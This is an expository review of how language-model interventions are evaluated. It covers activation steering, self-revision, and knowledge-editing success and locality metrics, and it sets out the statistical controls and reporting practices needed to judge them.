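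An experiment can test whether a model uses an encoded value by changing that value and checking whether later computation changes to match. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a value of 0 or 1 that depended on the order of the moves. They altered the activations that encoded this value, left the written text alone, and let the model process the next move. The next state followed from the altered value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, against about 2% for comparable random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed with it, so the edit had not simply inserted a fixed answer.

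Other information can be easy to read from a model but useless for steering it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a "correctness direction" in a small model they had trained on the ChainSearch arithmetic task. The model combines six numbers to reach a target, and may abandon a line of calculation and go back. A program can check each answer exactly, and they never used the same target in both training and testing, so the probe had fewer shortcuts than in the medical study. By the end of a solution, the probe predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.94.

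The researchers then built steering vectors in three ways: from the probe, from the difference between average activations on right and wrong solutions, and by direct optimisation to make correct answers more probable. They compared results on the same problems with and without steering. On 256 problems, the difference vector improved 5 answers and worsened 4, and the optimised vector improved 5 and worsened 3. The probe's vector, applied to all 22 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), improved 3 and worsened 7. On 512 problems, reversing the difference vector did not consistently worsen results, and choosing heads at random worked about as well as choosing the most promising ones.

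None of these splits differs significantly from an even one. But the tests are small: with eight changed answers, even seven improvements and one loss would give p = 0.07. These results rule out a large, reliable benefit but not a slight one.

### Models that revise their own answers

The same counts apply when the intervention is only a request to think again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and answer again without outside information. After two rounds, accuracy had fallen on every benchmark they reported. GPT-3.5's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell only from 75.9% to 74.7%, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single round. They attribute the difference to the wrong options in CommonSenseQA, which often look relevant,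 so a request to find problems with an answer can push the model towards one of them.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the reference answers to decide when to stop revising. Right answers are then never revised, so accuracy cannot fall. Under this procedure, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Random guessing would produce most of this gain, so it is weak evidence that the model can correct itself. CommonSenseQA has five options, so a model that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, at most twice, would correct half of its errors and reach about 88%.

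Those results concern models from 2023. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 newer open models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text), GSM8K (the same grade-school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and effect). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. *AhaPro* (2026) compares the first answer a model settles on in its reasoning with its final answer, using Chinese picture puzzles.

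| Model and task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 381 of 1,089 | 44 of 230 | +337 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 130 of 270 | 44 of 1,049 | +86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 27 of 99 | 31 of 1,220 | −4 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 96 of 463 | 40 of 2,807 | +56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 122 of 349 | 159 of 2,921 | −37 |
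| Qwen 3.8 Max, picture puzzles | 23 of 101 | 6 of 101 | +17 |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 of its wrong answers (27%) but turned 31 right answers wrong. Two runs of an unchanged model could easily produce similar counts, since Zhang sampled this model's answers at random. Nearly half of its first attempts also hit a length limit before the reasoning ended, so some changes may only reflect where the text broke off.

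Llama-3.1-70B is harder to classify. It changed 35% of its wrong answers and only 5% of its right ones, so its revisions were far more selective than noise that changes all answers at the same rate. But a rerun is selective too, because uncertain answers change more readily, and on average it gains as many right answers as it loses. Llama-3.1-70B lost slightly more than it gained.

The picture puzzles give the clearest evidence that the second answer contains information the first one lacked. Each solution is a phrase rather than one of a few options, so a random change would almost never produce it. Qwen 3.7 Plus also gained, correcting 20 of 203 wrong answers and changing 4 right ones to wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong answers, excluding one doubtful case, and had no net gain.

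The wording of a request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same BoolQ questions with five different requests to revise, holding the first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral request least. More forceful requests to switch added more right answers made wrong than wrong answers corrected. Some corrections may therefore come from a general tendency to change answers under pressure.

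*Room to Reconsider* (2026) uses a probe to test whether corrections depend on a general tendency to change answers. The probe is trained only on wrong answers, to predict which ones a model will correct. If corrections depend on such a tendency, the same probe should also predict which right answers the model will abandon. When the models had to reply briefly, it predicted this modestly well, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.69. When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens, the AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.49, no better than guessing. Having space to reason seems to separate corrections from the abandonment of right answers, at least for that model.

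### When the right information comes from a stronger model

A model that revises its own answer receives no new facts. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) instead let a stronger model write part of the solution. A model with 0.6 billion parameters worked on mathematics problems. Wherever its predictions diverged sharply from those of a model with 8 billion parameters, the larger model supplied the next token, and then the smaller model continued.

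With about 13% of tokens replaced, 152 of 400 problems went from failure to success and only 3 went the other way. Shen and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem and counted a success if at least one was right. Under this rule, a problem that the small model always solved could fall to a success rate of 30% per attempt and still pass 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), so the count of 3 can miss large drops in accuracy on individual problems. The overall improvement is still clear, because average accuracy per attempt rose from 13.0% to 52.4%.

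Controls show that it matters which tokens are replaced. Replacing 25% of the small model's tokens with the stronger model's at random positions gave an accuracy of 26.4%, and replacing the first 25% gave 25.7%. Replacing only about 4%, where the models disagreed most, gave 29.1%. But even replacement at random positions doubled the small model's accuracy, because the new tokens still came from the stronger model. This control randomises only the positions, so it provides little evidence of how the small model would respond to random disturbance.

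### The controls that a claim of correction needs

The first control is a rerun with no intervention, using the same decoding settings and marking rules as the real test. It measures how many answers change without the intervention. Greedy decoding should reduce that number to almost zero, but only if the tester also used it for the original answers. With sampling, one rerun may be unrepresentative, but several give an idea of the usual range.

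The second control is a set of random interventions of the same size, at the same place in the model and on the same questions. Size matters because a larger intervention changes more answers, whatever its direction. In Basu and colleagues' study, the random vector produced a net gain of zero at strength 1 and a net loss of 6 at strength 5, so a control at low strength cannot replace one at high strength.

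A steering vector can outperform a random vector of the same length without being specific to its task. Shih and colleagues compared steering vectors for simple language tasks with other vectors of equal length, and scored each by how far it moved the model's probabilities towards the desired answer. For English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model, the intended vector scored 0.82 and no other scored above 0.09. For turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three other structured vectors, including one built for a different task, scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A comparison with the random vector alone would have made the intended vector look specific to its task. Testers should therefore also include vectors that encode something real but irrelevant to the task.

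The third control is a paired test of the questions on which two runs differ. The usual choice is McNemar's test. With C corrections and B broken answers, it computes

(C − B)² / (C + B)

The test squares the difference between the number of answers corrected and the number spoiled, then divides by their sum. If both kinds of change are equally likely, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) applies the test to a model that answers questions about sound recordings and sometimes interrupts its reasoning with a remark such as "Let me listen again". Among 1,132 replies with such an interruption, 99 answers changed from wrong to right and 56 from right to wrong. The result is 43² / 155 = 11.9, so merely rerunning the model is a poor explanation for the gain. Random noise is an even poorer explanation, because the model began with 724 right answers and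 408 wrong ones. Noise would have spoiled more answers than it corrected, even on yes-or-no questions, where changing a wrong answer always corrects it. The test can't show that the interruption caused the gain, since further reasoning without it might have helped as much.

A paired test should also compare the real intervention directly with the random one. Even if the real intervention differs significantly from the unchanged model and the random one does not, the difference between the two interventions may still be small enough to be due to chance.

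A method that uses extra computation needs to be compared with a control that uses a similar amount. Huang and colleagues found that three copies of GPT-3.5 debating mathematics problems reached 83.0% accuracy with nine replies per problem. A majority vote over nine independent replies reached 88.2%, so the debate gave no benefit beyond that of repeated sampling.

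## What an edit's success score measures

Luck is a smaller worry in knowledge editing than in steering or self-revision, because the tester chooses the new answer in advance. The success score, usually called efficacy, is doubtful because researchers compute it in several ways, and the same edit can succeed under one and fail under another.

### Where the edit targets come from

*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) describes each edit with a question, the model's current answer and an alternative that the edited model should prefer. The success rate is the share of edits after which the model gives the alternative. The paper's opening example corrects a mistake, changing the model's answer for the capital of Namibia from Namibia to Windhoek.

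The researchers' tests did not require the edit target to be true. For true-or-false claims, the target was the opposite of the model's label. For questions, they used zsRE, a dataset of factual questions with human rewordings, and took the targets from beam search, which keeps several highly probable replies instead of one. The top reply was the model's answer, and the lower-ranked replies became the targets. The model already rates such a target as likely, so a small change to the model may be enough to make it the top reply.

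Several methods scored close to 100%, partly because of how they worked. Fine-tuning stopped as soon as the model gave the target answer, so it could fail only by reaching the limit of 100 steps. Fine-tuning all layers succeeded on every question, but the model then kept only 68% of its other answers.

Hase and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, measured how much the choice of target matters. On zsRE, one editing method succeeded in 97.4% of cases when the targets came from the model's own runner-up answers and in 94.5% when they were the correct answers, so the failure rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5%. This doesn't show that truth makes an answer harder to install, since the correct answers may have started out less probable than the runners-up. Hase and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well editing fixes models, and proposed testing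 it on questions the model gets wrong, with the correct answer as the target.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) responds differently to the same criticism, that likely targets make editing look easy, by testing edits with unlikely ones. Its dataset, CounterFact, has 21,919 records, each with a false statement that the edited model should produce. In a record that Pohl and colleagues reprint, the model should complete "Leonardo Balada found employment in" with Paris instead of Pittsburgh. A model is unlikely to have learned this from its training text, so if it says Paris after the edit, the edit is almost certainly the reason.

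The choice works well but not perfectly. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false target a higher probability than the true answer in 22% of cases, and the larger GPT-J did so in 16%.

False targets suited Meng and colleagues' purpose, which was to find where a model stores facts. They offered their editing method, ROME, as a research tool rather than a practical one. But when the model was right to begin with, a successful CounterFact edit makes its answer wrong, which would be counted as a broken answer in a tally of outcomes. The edit's success shows that the method can overwrite a fact, but not how well it corrects an error. A model that is wrong about Balada may have seen little about him in training and spread its probability over many cities, or it may have learned a common misconception. Its other knowledge may also support the true answer, but would tend to contradict a false one.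 These conditions could make an edit easier or harder, and a test with false targets can't show which.

### Efficacy as a comparison and as a match

For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful if

P(target) > P(old answer)

and the efficacy score is the share of edits that pass. As in the founding-year example, a third answer can then win unnoticed. Suppose that after the Balada edit, the model gives Pittsburgh a probability of 5%, Paris 8% and New York 60%. The edit counts as a success, although the model would write New York. A tester who requires an exact match with the target would record a failure.

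Meng and colleagues also report the target's average lead over the old answer, P(target) − P(old answer), which is three percentage points in this example. A large average lead rules out the problem. ROME's efficacy score on GPT-2 XL was 100%, with an average lead of 97.9 points. The target's probability must therefore average at least 97.9%, which leaves almost none for a third answer. KnowledgeEditor, the method of De Cao and colleagues, scored 84.3% with an average lead of 33.9 points. On reworded prompts it scored 75.4% with an average lead of only 14.6 points, so that score is weak evidence of what the model would write.

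Even a large lead on the original prompt is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME finds its new vector by maximising the target's probability on that same prompt, with various snippets of text placed before it. A near-perfect score on that prompt mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes a common variant that compares the average loss per token. The loss of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. If an old answer is one token with a probability of 5%, its loss is 3.0. If a target has four tokens and a total probability of 3%, its total loss is 3.5, but its average is 0.88. The target has the lower average loss although it is less probable. Long names benefit most, because after "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are easy to predict.

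Pohl and colleagues used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that inserts many facts at once, to put CounterFact facts into GPT-J, 16 at a time. They scored the same edits in three ways. Some test questions are about neighbouring facts that should not change, so an unedited model can pass those.

| Scoring method | Unedited model | After MEMIT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer more probable than the alternative | 61.4% | 86.6% | 25.2 |
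| Share of answer tokens ranked first | 9.5% | 31.2% | 21.7 |
| Expected answer appears in the generated text | 20.0% | 46.2% | 26.2 |

Scores after editing differ by up to 55 points between scoring methods, but the gains over the unedited model differ by less than five. A score of 87% under one scoring method and 31% under another can therefore reflect much the same improvement, and neither is very informative without the unedited model's score. The scoring method also changed the ranking of the four editing methods that Pohl and colleagues compared. MEMIT came first by probability comparison, third by generated text and last by answer tokens.

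### How teacher forcing supplies the answer

The second row of that table relies on teacher forcing, a technique from training in which the model predicts each word from the real words before it, regardless of what it predicted earlier. Many people who test edits do the same, so the model sees the earlier words of the correct answer, which a user's question would not include.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", and the example counts each word as one token for simplicity.

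1. After the question, the edited model's most probable word is "Beyoncé". The target begins with "BC", so this is a miss.
2. The software discards "Beyoncé" and feeds in "BC". The model now predicts "Jean", which is a match.
3. After "BC Jean", it predicts "is" instead of "and", another miss.
4. The software feeds in "and", and the model predicts "Toby", a match.
5. After "BC Jean and Toby", it predicts "Gad", a match.

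The software stops here because the target has five words. Three of the five match, so the edit scores 60%. On its own, the same model writes "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong.

The difference lies in what the model reads before each token. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) sets it out in formulas. With x for the question, y* for the target and ŷ for the model's own choices, they amount to this:

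teacher forcing: ŷⱼ = most probable token after x, y*₁, …, y*ⱼ₋₁

free decoding: ŷⱼ = most probable token after x, ŷ₁, …, ŷⱼ₋₁

In free decoding, one wrong token can change the rest of the reply. Teacher forcing prevents this by replacing each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next.

Partial credit can also give points to wrong answers, including the one the edit should have replaced. Suppose an edit should change the World Health Organization's founding year from 1946 to 1948, with each year split into two tokens as before. Replies of 1949 and 1946 would both score 50%.

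Teacher forcing inflates partial scores, but not a score of 100% on a single edit. If every prediction matches the target, the software never had to replace one, so greedy decoding from the same prompt would begin with the target. The score doesn't measure what the model writes after that.

That guarantee fails if the model reasons before it answers, because the target then no longer comes directly after the prompt. *CRANE* (2026) describes such a case in a model that processes both images and text. The edit was meant to make the model identify a picture of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit's score under teacher forcing was nearly perfect. But when the model generated freely, it correctly identified the building in its reasoning, rejected the edited fact and gave the original answer.

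### The same edits under realistic conditions

Yang and colleagues measured how much these habits matter. They collected 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets and kept those that each model had answered wrongly, which left 12,715 for Llama-2-7b-chat. They used the true answers as edit targets, edited one fact at a time, starting from the original model each time, and scored each edit in two ways. For the older score, they gave the model the bare question, used teacher forcing, cut the reply to the target's length and calculated the share of tokens that matched. For the more realistic score, they put instructions before the question, let the model write until it reached a normal stopping point, and had a second language model judge the reply.

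| Method | How it makes an edit | Older scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tunes one layer on the new answer | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | Changes one layer's lookup table | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Spreads the change over several layers | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | Uses a second network to compute the change | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | Adds a separate memory for edits | 99.8% | 21.6% |
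| GRACE | Stores edits in a codebook outside the weights | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| **Average** | | **96.8%** | **38.5%** |

Yang and colleagues present the two averages as earlier reported performance against real performance. The 96.8% is also the six methods' average on these same questions under the older scoring. Both columns therefore use the same questions, model and edits, and the whole 58-point gap comes from how the tester asks the questions and marks the answers.

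To find out which habit matters most, they changed the parts of the test separately, using 3,000 questions and another model, Llama-3-8b. Their results can be arranged as a series in which each row changes one more thing:

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scoring | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Model writes freely | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
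| A judge replaces token matching | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Model chooses where to stop | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| Instructions precede the question | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0% | 10.8% |

With the bare question, supplying the right tokens made little difference, except for WISE. Scores collapsed when the model had to end its own reply, because edited models often gave the target and then kept writing. Asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, whose target was "April 1st", wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. A reader still learns the right name from the first reply, but the second is useless. The realistic score therefore measures whether the edited model gives a usable reply, which is a stricter test than whether it produces the target at all.

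Instructions help most of the edited models stop, which is why FT-M recovers from 20% to 53% in the last row. But they also make the prompt differ from the one used for the edit, which can lower the score. When Yang and colleagues added instructions but still cut replies to the target's length, the judge accepted 75% of FT-M's answers, down from 100%, and almost none of GRACE's. GRACE applies a stored edit only when the prompt matches the edited question closely enough, and a few words of instruction seem enough to prevent a match.

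The study also allows a rough comparison of false and true targets. Under realistic scoring, edits averaged 55.7% across three models on CounterFact, where the targets are false, and 38.9% on questions the models had got wrong, where the targets are true. This fits the suspicion that success with false targets overstates success at correcting errors. But the gap may have another cause, because CounterFact consists of short statements to complete, while the other set consists of ordinary questions on varied subjects.

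All these figures are for single edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, the realistic score averaged about 9%, although FT-M still reached 40.5%.

### Errors confirmed before the edit

In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already built a test that edits a model toward true answers on questions it was confirmed to get wrong. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who studied self-correction.) They did this because popular datasets do not check whether the model is wrong before the edit. Unedited Llama2-7B scored 47% on a set of recent facts, 37% on zsRE and 61% on a set of biographies.

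The HalluEditBench benchmark draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers extracted 143,557 facts on 26 topics and removed those with more than one correct answer. "What country has diplomatic relations with Canada?", for instance, has too many right answers for a tester to call a reply wrong. They turned the remaining facts into questions, put them to three models and, for each model, kept the questions it answered incorrectly. Each model made between 12,619 and 14,366 errors, and the researchers sampled about 2,000 per model.

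The efficacy test then repeats exactly these questions. Every model starts at 0% because its collection contains only questions it got wrong. The models generated their answers without random sampling, so few should change on a rerun. A score of 60% therefore means the edits corrected about 60% of the errors.

FT-M scored 100% or just below on all three older datasets, but only about 60% on HalluEditBench for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the older assessments were unreliable.

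The missing check for errors cannot explain the fall by itself. If an edited model scores E and the unedited one scored S, and no right answer broke, then the share of errors corrected is

(E − S) / (100% − S)

On the recent facts, ROME rose from 47.4% to 97.4%, correcting 95% of the initial errors, and FT-M rose to 100%, correcting all of them. A high starting score can make a weak method look better, but it cannot explain the difference between 60% and 100%. The questions in HalluEditBench may be harder, or the marking may differ. Yang and colleagues' results make the marking a likely explanation, because a change in marking lowered FT-M's score from 100% to 61% on identical edits. The marking may also inflate the starting scores. In Pohl and colleagues' tests, unedited GPT-J scored 28% on zsRE when they counted matching tokens, and 7% when they searched its written replies for the answer.

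GRACE has the highest efficacy in HalluEditBench but the lowest realistic score in Yang and colleagues' test. HalluEditBench measures efficacy with the same question that revealed the error, which favours GRACE because it looks up stored questions. Yang and colleagues add instructions to the prompt. A developer whose users phrase their questions freely should expect results closer to those of Yang and colleagues.

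When an edit fails, HalluEditBench's efficacy score is also the same whether the model keeps its old error or gives a different wrong answer.

### What later work has changed

The practice of confirming an error before editing has spread to other fields. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) applies editing to models that write code and sometimes recommend outdated functions. Its benchmark edits a model only when it produces the outdated function. An earlier code benchmark set a target without checking whether the model could already write it.

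Scores have fallen further on harder material. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on descriptions of whole events instead of single facts. Most methods that change the model's weights performed poorly even with one edit at a time, and failed almost completely after a series of edits.

Scoring has improved less evenly. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) cites work as recent as 2026 that still uses teacher forcing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* treats free decoding as a core measure and cites Yang and colleagues for the reason. *HoReN* (2026) falls between the two. It lets the model generate from its own tokens, but limits the reply to the target's length and scores the share of tokens that match. Under this rule, the earlier reply of 1949 would still get half credit, and the test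 would not show anything the model adds after the target.

When a tester searches a reply for the edit's target, a longer reply is more likely to contain a match by accident. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* objects that most edit targets have fewer than five tokens, while realistic tests often let the reply run to 512. Pohl and colleagues give the example of the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi, whose place of work should be Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament, but the search counted a success because the model wrote several sentences later that he was born in Rome. In their manual check of 200 examples, such false matches began to increase beyond about 30 tokens. Cutting replies short reduces these matches but hides errors, so a tester who keeps the full reply needs a person or a capable model to judge it.

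### Facts that should stay the same

An edit should also leave other facts alone, a property researchers call specificity or locality. De Cao and colleagues measured it by comparing the edited model's other answers with the original model's, whether or not the original answers were right.

For CounterFact, Meng and colleagues used a different comparison. After an edit that changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, a tester can check that, for another physicist such as Robert Millikan, the model still gives "physics" a higher probability than "medicine". This comparison could miss a change between two other answers. GPT-2 XL called Millikan an astronomer before the edit, and after one version of fine-tuning it gave his field as the study of the human mind.

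In January 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, set out three objections to scores of this kind:

- The dataset's answer may not be what the model said before the edit, so a mismatch afterwards is no evidence of damage.
- Token matching and probability comparisons partly reflect how well the words of an answer fit together, whatever the question was.
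- Each question counts only as passed or failed. Exact matching fails a model for writing "MIT" in place of the full name, while a comparison of two answers ignores any change that does not reverse their order.

The paper tests the first two objections with an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 zsRE questions about facts that edits should leave alone. Only 33% of the model's replies agreed with the dataset's answer, and only 0.5% of those matched the reference text exactly. Under teacher forcing, the model got 40.6% of tokens right where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6% where it did not, so the score is almost the same whether or not the model knows the fact.

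Liu and colleagues then tested whether the scores change when editing damages the model. MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge. They inserted 2,000 facts at once and varied this setting from a hundredth to a hundred times its usual value. As an alternative to the older scores, they compared the edited model with the original, for instance by checking whether the most probable first token of the reply was the same.

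| Score | Unedited | Strongest protection | Usual protection | Weakest protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: old answer beats target | 89.3% | 89.7% | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| CounterFact: same first token as before | 100% | 95.4% | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| zsRE: tokens that match the reference | 38.5% | 39.4% | 43.4% | 42.9% |
| zsRE: same first token as before | 100% | 82.6% | 43.6% | 29.4% |

A normal set of edits lowered the usual CounterFact score by less than two points, yet the first token changed on almost a quarter of the questions. The zsRE score even rose after editing, which a measure of preservation should not do, possibly because 2,000 edits in the dataset's short style lead the model to answer other questions in that style too. The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect other knowledge, matched 45.3% of zsRE tokens compared with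 MEMIT's 43.3%, but it kept the same first token on only 32.6% of questions, compared with MEMIT's 46.0%.

Liu and colleagues propose two measures that compare the model before and after an edit without needing a reference answer. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities are identical before and after the edit and grows as they differ more. The other is the share of the k most probable next tokens that are the same before and after.

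These measures use De Cao and colleagues' idea of comparing the model with itself before and after the edit, but they cover only the start of the reply. A model that used to begin with "He" and now begins with "Millikan" may still state the same fact. The evidence that the new measures work is also somewhat circular. Liu and colleagues judge them by how closely they track a setting that limits changes inside the model, and any measure of change should do well on that test. Their finding that the older scores don't respond to this setting is more convincing.

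Comparing a model's answers before and after an edit cannot show whether a change did harm. Hase and colleagues found that after an edit on zsRE, about 96% of the other answers that had been right stayed the same, compared with 75% of those that had been wrong. Many of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. Such changes don't affect a score based on reference answers, but they lower an unchanged-answer rate as much as the loss of a correct answer does.

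The result also depends on which questions are used. On another dataset, Hase and colleagues found that an edit left 64% of randomly chosen answers unchanged, but only 48% of answers to other questions about the same person. HalluEditBench uses closely related questions like these, such as who OpenAI's chief executive is after an edit to its chief scientist. On two of its three models, most methods left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged.

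### What to state about an edit

A report on an edit should first say whether the target answer is true, according to which source and on what date. HalluEditBench uses OpenAI's chief scientist as one of its examples. That position changed hands in 2024, so a target naming the new chief scientist would have been false a year earlier. If the targets are deliberately false, the score measures how well the edit overwrites the model's answers, and the report should not call it a correction rate.

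A paper that reports a success score should also give the model's answer before the edit, obtained with the same prompt and decoding settings as the answer afterwards. It should separately count the questions on which the model already gave the target answer, because the edit had nothing to correct there. Giving the answers before and after the edit for neighbouring facts too, and marking them against a reference, would distinguish lost knowledge from a change between wrong answers.

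Papers should also provide the full reply, any instructions, the stopping rule and the marking method. Readers can then see whether the model gave the target answer and stopped, repeated it, or contradicted it in the next sentence.

Finally, the report should include how many of the failed edits produced a third answer, neither the old one nor the right one. If most failures left the old answer in place, the edits were probably too weak, and a stronger setting might help. If most produced a new error, the edits were strong enough to remove the old answer but did not replace it with the right one, and anyone who had learned to watch for the old mistakes now faces unfamiliar ones.

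## Whether an edit changes the stored fact or only the reply

An edited model may write the target, stop cleanly and satisfy a careful judge on the usual prompt, yet give its old answer when the same fact is tested in another way. Such a change is a shallow edit, which researchers also call "superficial editing" or "surface compliance".

An answer that a model learned in training usually carries over to different kinds of questions. A model that learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 can usually give the year when the question is reworded, accept a statement that gives 1948 as the founding year, reject one that gives 1946, and work out how old the organisation was in 1956. Tests for shallow edits check how far an edited answer carries over to such questions.

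The simplest of these tests is to reword the question. *CRANE* reports an extreme case in a model that processes both images and text. GRACE, which stores edits in a codebook outside the weights, produced the target answer for 91.2% of the original questions, but for only 0.2% of reworded ones and 0.3% of those with a different photograph of the same thing. Neither kind of variant matches the codebook, so the model uses its unchanged weights. Rewording can also distinguish methods that do equally well on the edited prompt. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that its own editing method succeeds about as often as two rivals on edited prompts but much more often on reworded ones.

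### How an edit can produce the target by a shortcut

Methods that change the weights have no codebook, but they can be narrow for another reason. ROME, MEMIT and their successors act at one position in the prompt, usually the last token of the subject. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* illustrates the risk with the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". The unedited model completes it with "French", and the edit target is "English". The edit makes "Darrieux" produce a vector that favours "English" as the next word, but nothing penalises the model for writing "English" in sentences about Darrieux where it would be wrong.

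The paper compares this with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Adding a little meaningless noise to a photograph of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon, although the picture still shows a panda. An edit might likewise make a small change that triggers the word "English" but leaves the model's other information about Darrieux's language unchanged.

These models process text from left to right, which adds to the problem. The activations at "Darrieux" depend only on the words up to that point, so they are the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not". An edit at that position therefore cannot depend on the later words. If its vector favours "English" strongly enough, the later "not" may make no difference.

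### Adding "not" to the sentence

The paper tests this with nine editing methods, two models and four datasets, making 2,000 edits on each dataset. The edited model completes the original sentence and a version with "not" added, and the software counts how often the reply exactly matches the target. The target should rarely appear after "is not". The table shows the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its last column compares probabilities and has no figure for zsRE because that dataset doesn't supply old answers.

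| Dataset | Writes target after "is" | Writes target after "is not" | Rates target above old answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 91.4% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | – |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 92.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 80.3% |

After "is not", the model still writes the target in most cases on three of the datasets, but almost never on Wiki-Counterfact. The paper describes a collapse on all four and states that this kind of error is usually more common on Wiki-Counterfact, but its exact-match figures show the opposite. The difference is smaller in the last column. On Wiki-Counterfact, the target still beats the old answer in 80% of cases, so the model probably completes most of these sentences with a third phrase. The paper doesn't explain why this dataset behaves differently, and a tester who had used only Wiki-Counterfact and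 exact matching would have concluded that the edits handle negation well.

Unedited models may also handle negation badly. If the original model often completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", then writing the known answer after "not" is a general weakness, and the edited fact behaves like any other. The paper gives no figures for unedited models on negated sentences. A proper control would count how often the model writes its own answer after "is not" for facts it learned in training. If that share were also near 69%, the Multi-CounterFact result would give no reason to call the edits shallow.

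A reversed version of the experiment avoids this objection. The researchers edited the model with a denial, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then tested it on the same sentence without "not". The model edited with MEMIT gave the denied answer in 81.5% of cases on Multi-CounterFact and 43.6% on Wiki-Counterfact. The test sentence contains no negation for the model to mishandle, and an unedited model would seldom give an answer chosen to be false. So the edit itself installed the denied answer, as one would expect if it links the subject to a word and ignores the words between them. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original test, although few developers would make an edit from a denial.

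### Calling the new fact true or false

The same researchers turned each edited fact into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply with "True" or "False". They argue that judging a statement is about as hard as completing the sentence, so an edit that changed the stored fact should score about equally well on both. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the target answer in 93.4% of cases but scored only 37.3% on the statements. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 98.2% and 64.6% on the same two tests. On MQuAKE, Qwen scored 14.9% on the statements and Llama scored 32.8%.

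Every statement contains the edit target, so the expected reply is always "True". A model that always answered "True" would get full marks, and one biased towards "False" would score badly, whatever their weights contained. On the MQuAKE data, Qwen scored between 12% and 17% with eight of the nine methods. With the ninth, EMMET, it scored 74.1% but produced the target in only 38.2% of cases, so a general drift towards "True" seems a likelier explanation than unusually deep edits.

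The marking rule also affects the score. The researchers left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, because the edit deserves no credit for them. (They also left out those to which the unedited model gave neither reply.) But they kept statements that went from "True" to "False", so

score = (False → True) / [(False → True) + (False → False) + (True → False)]

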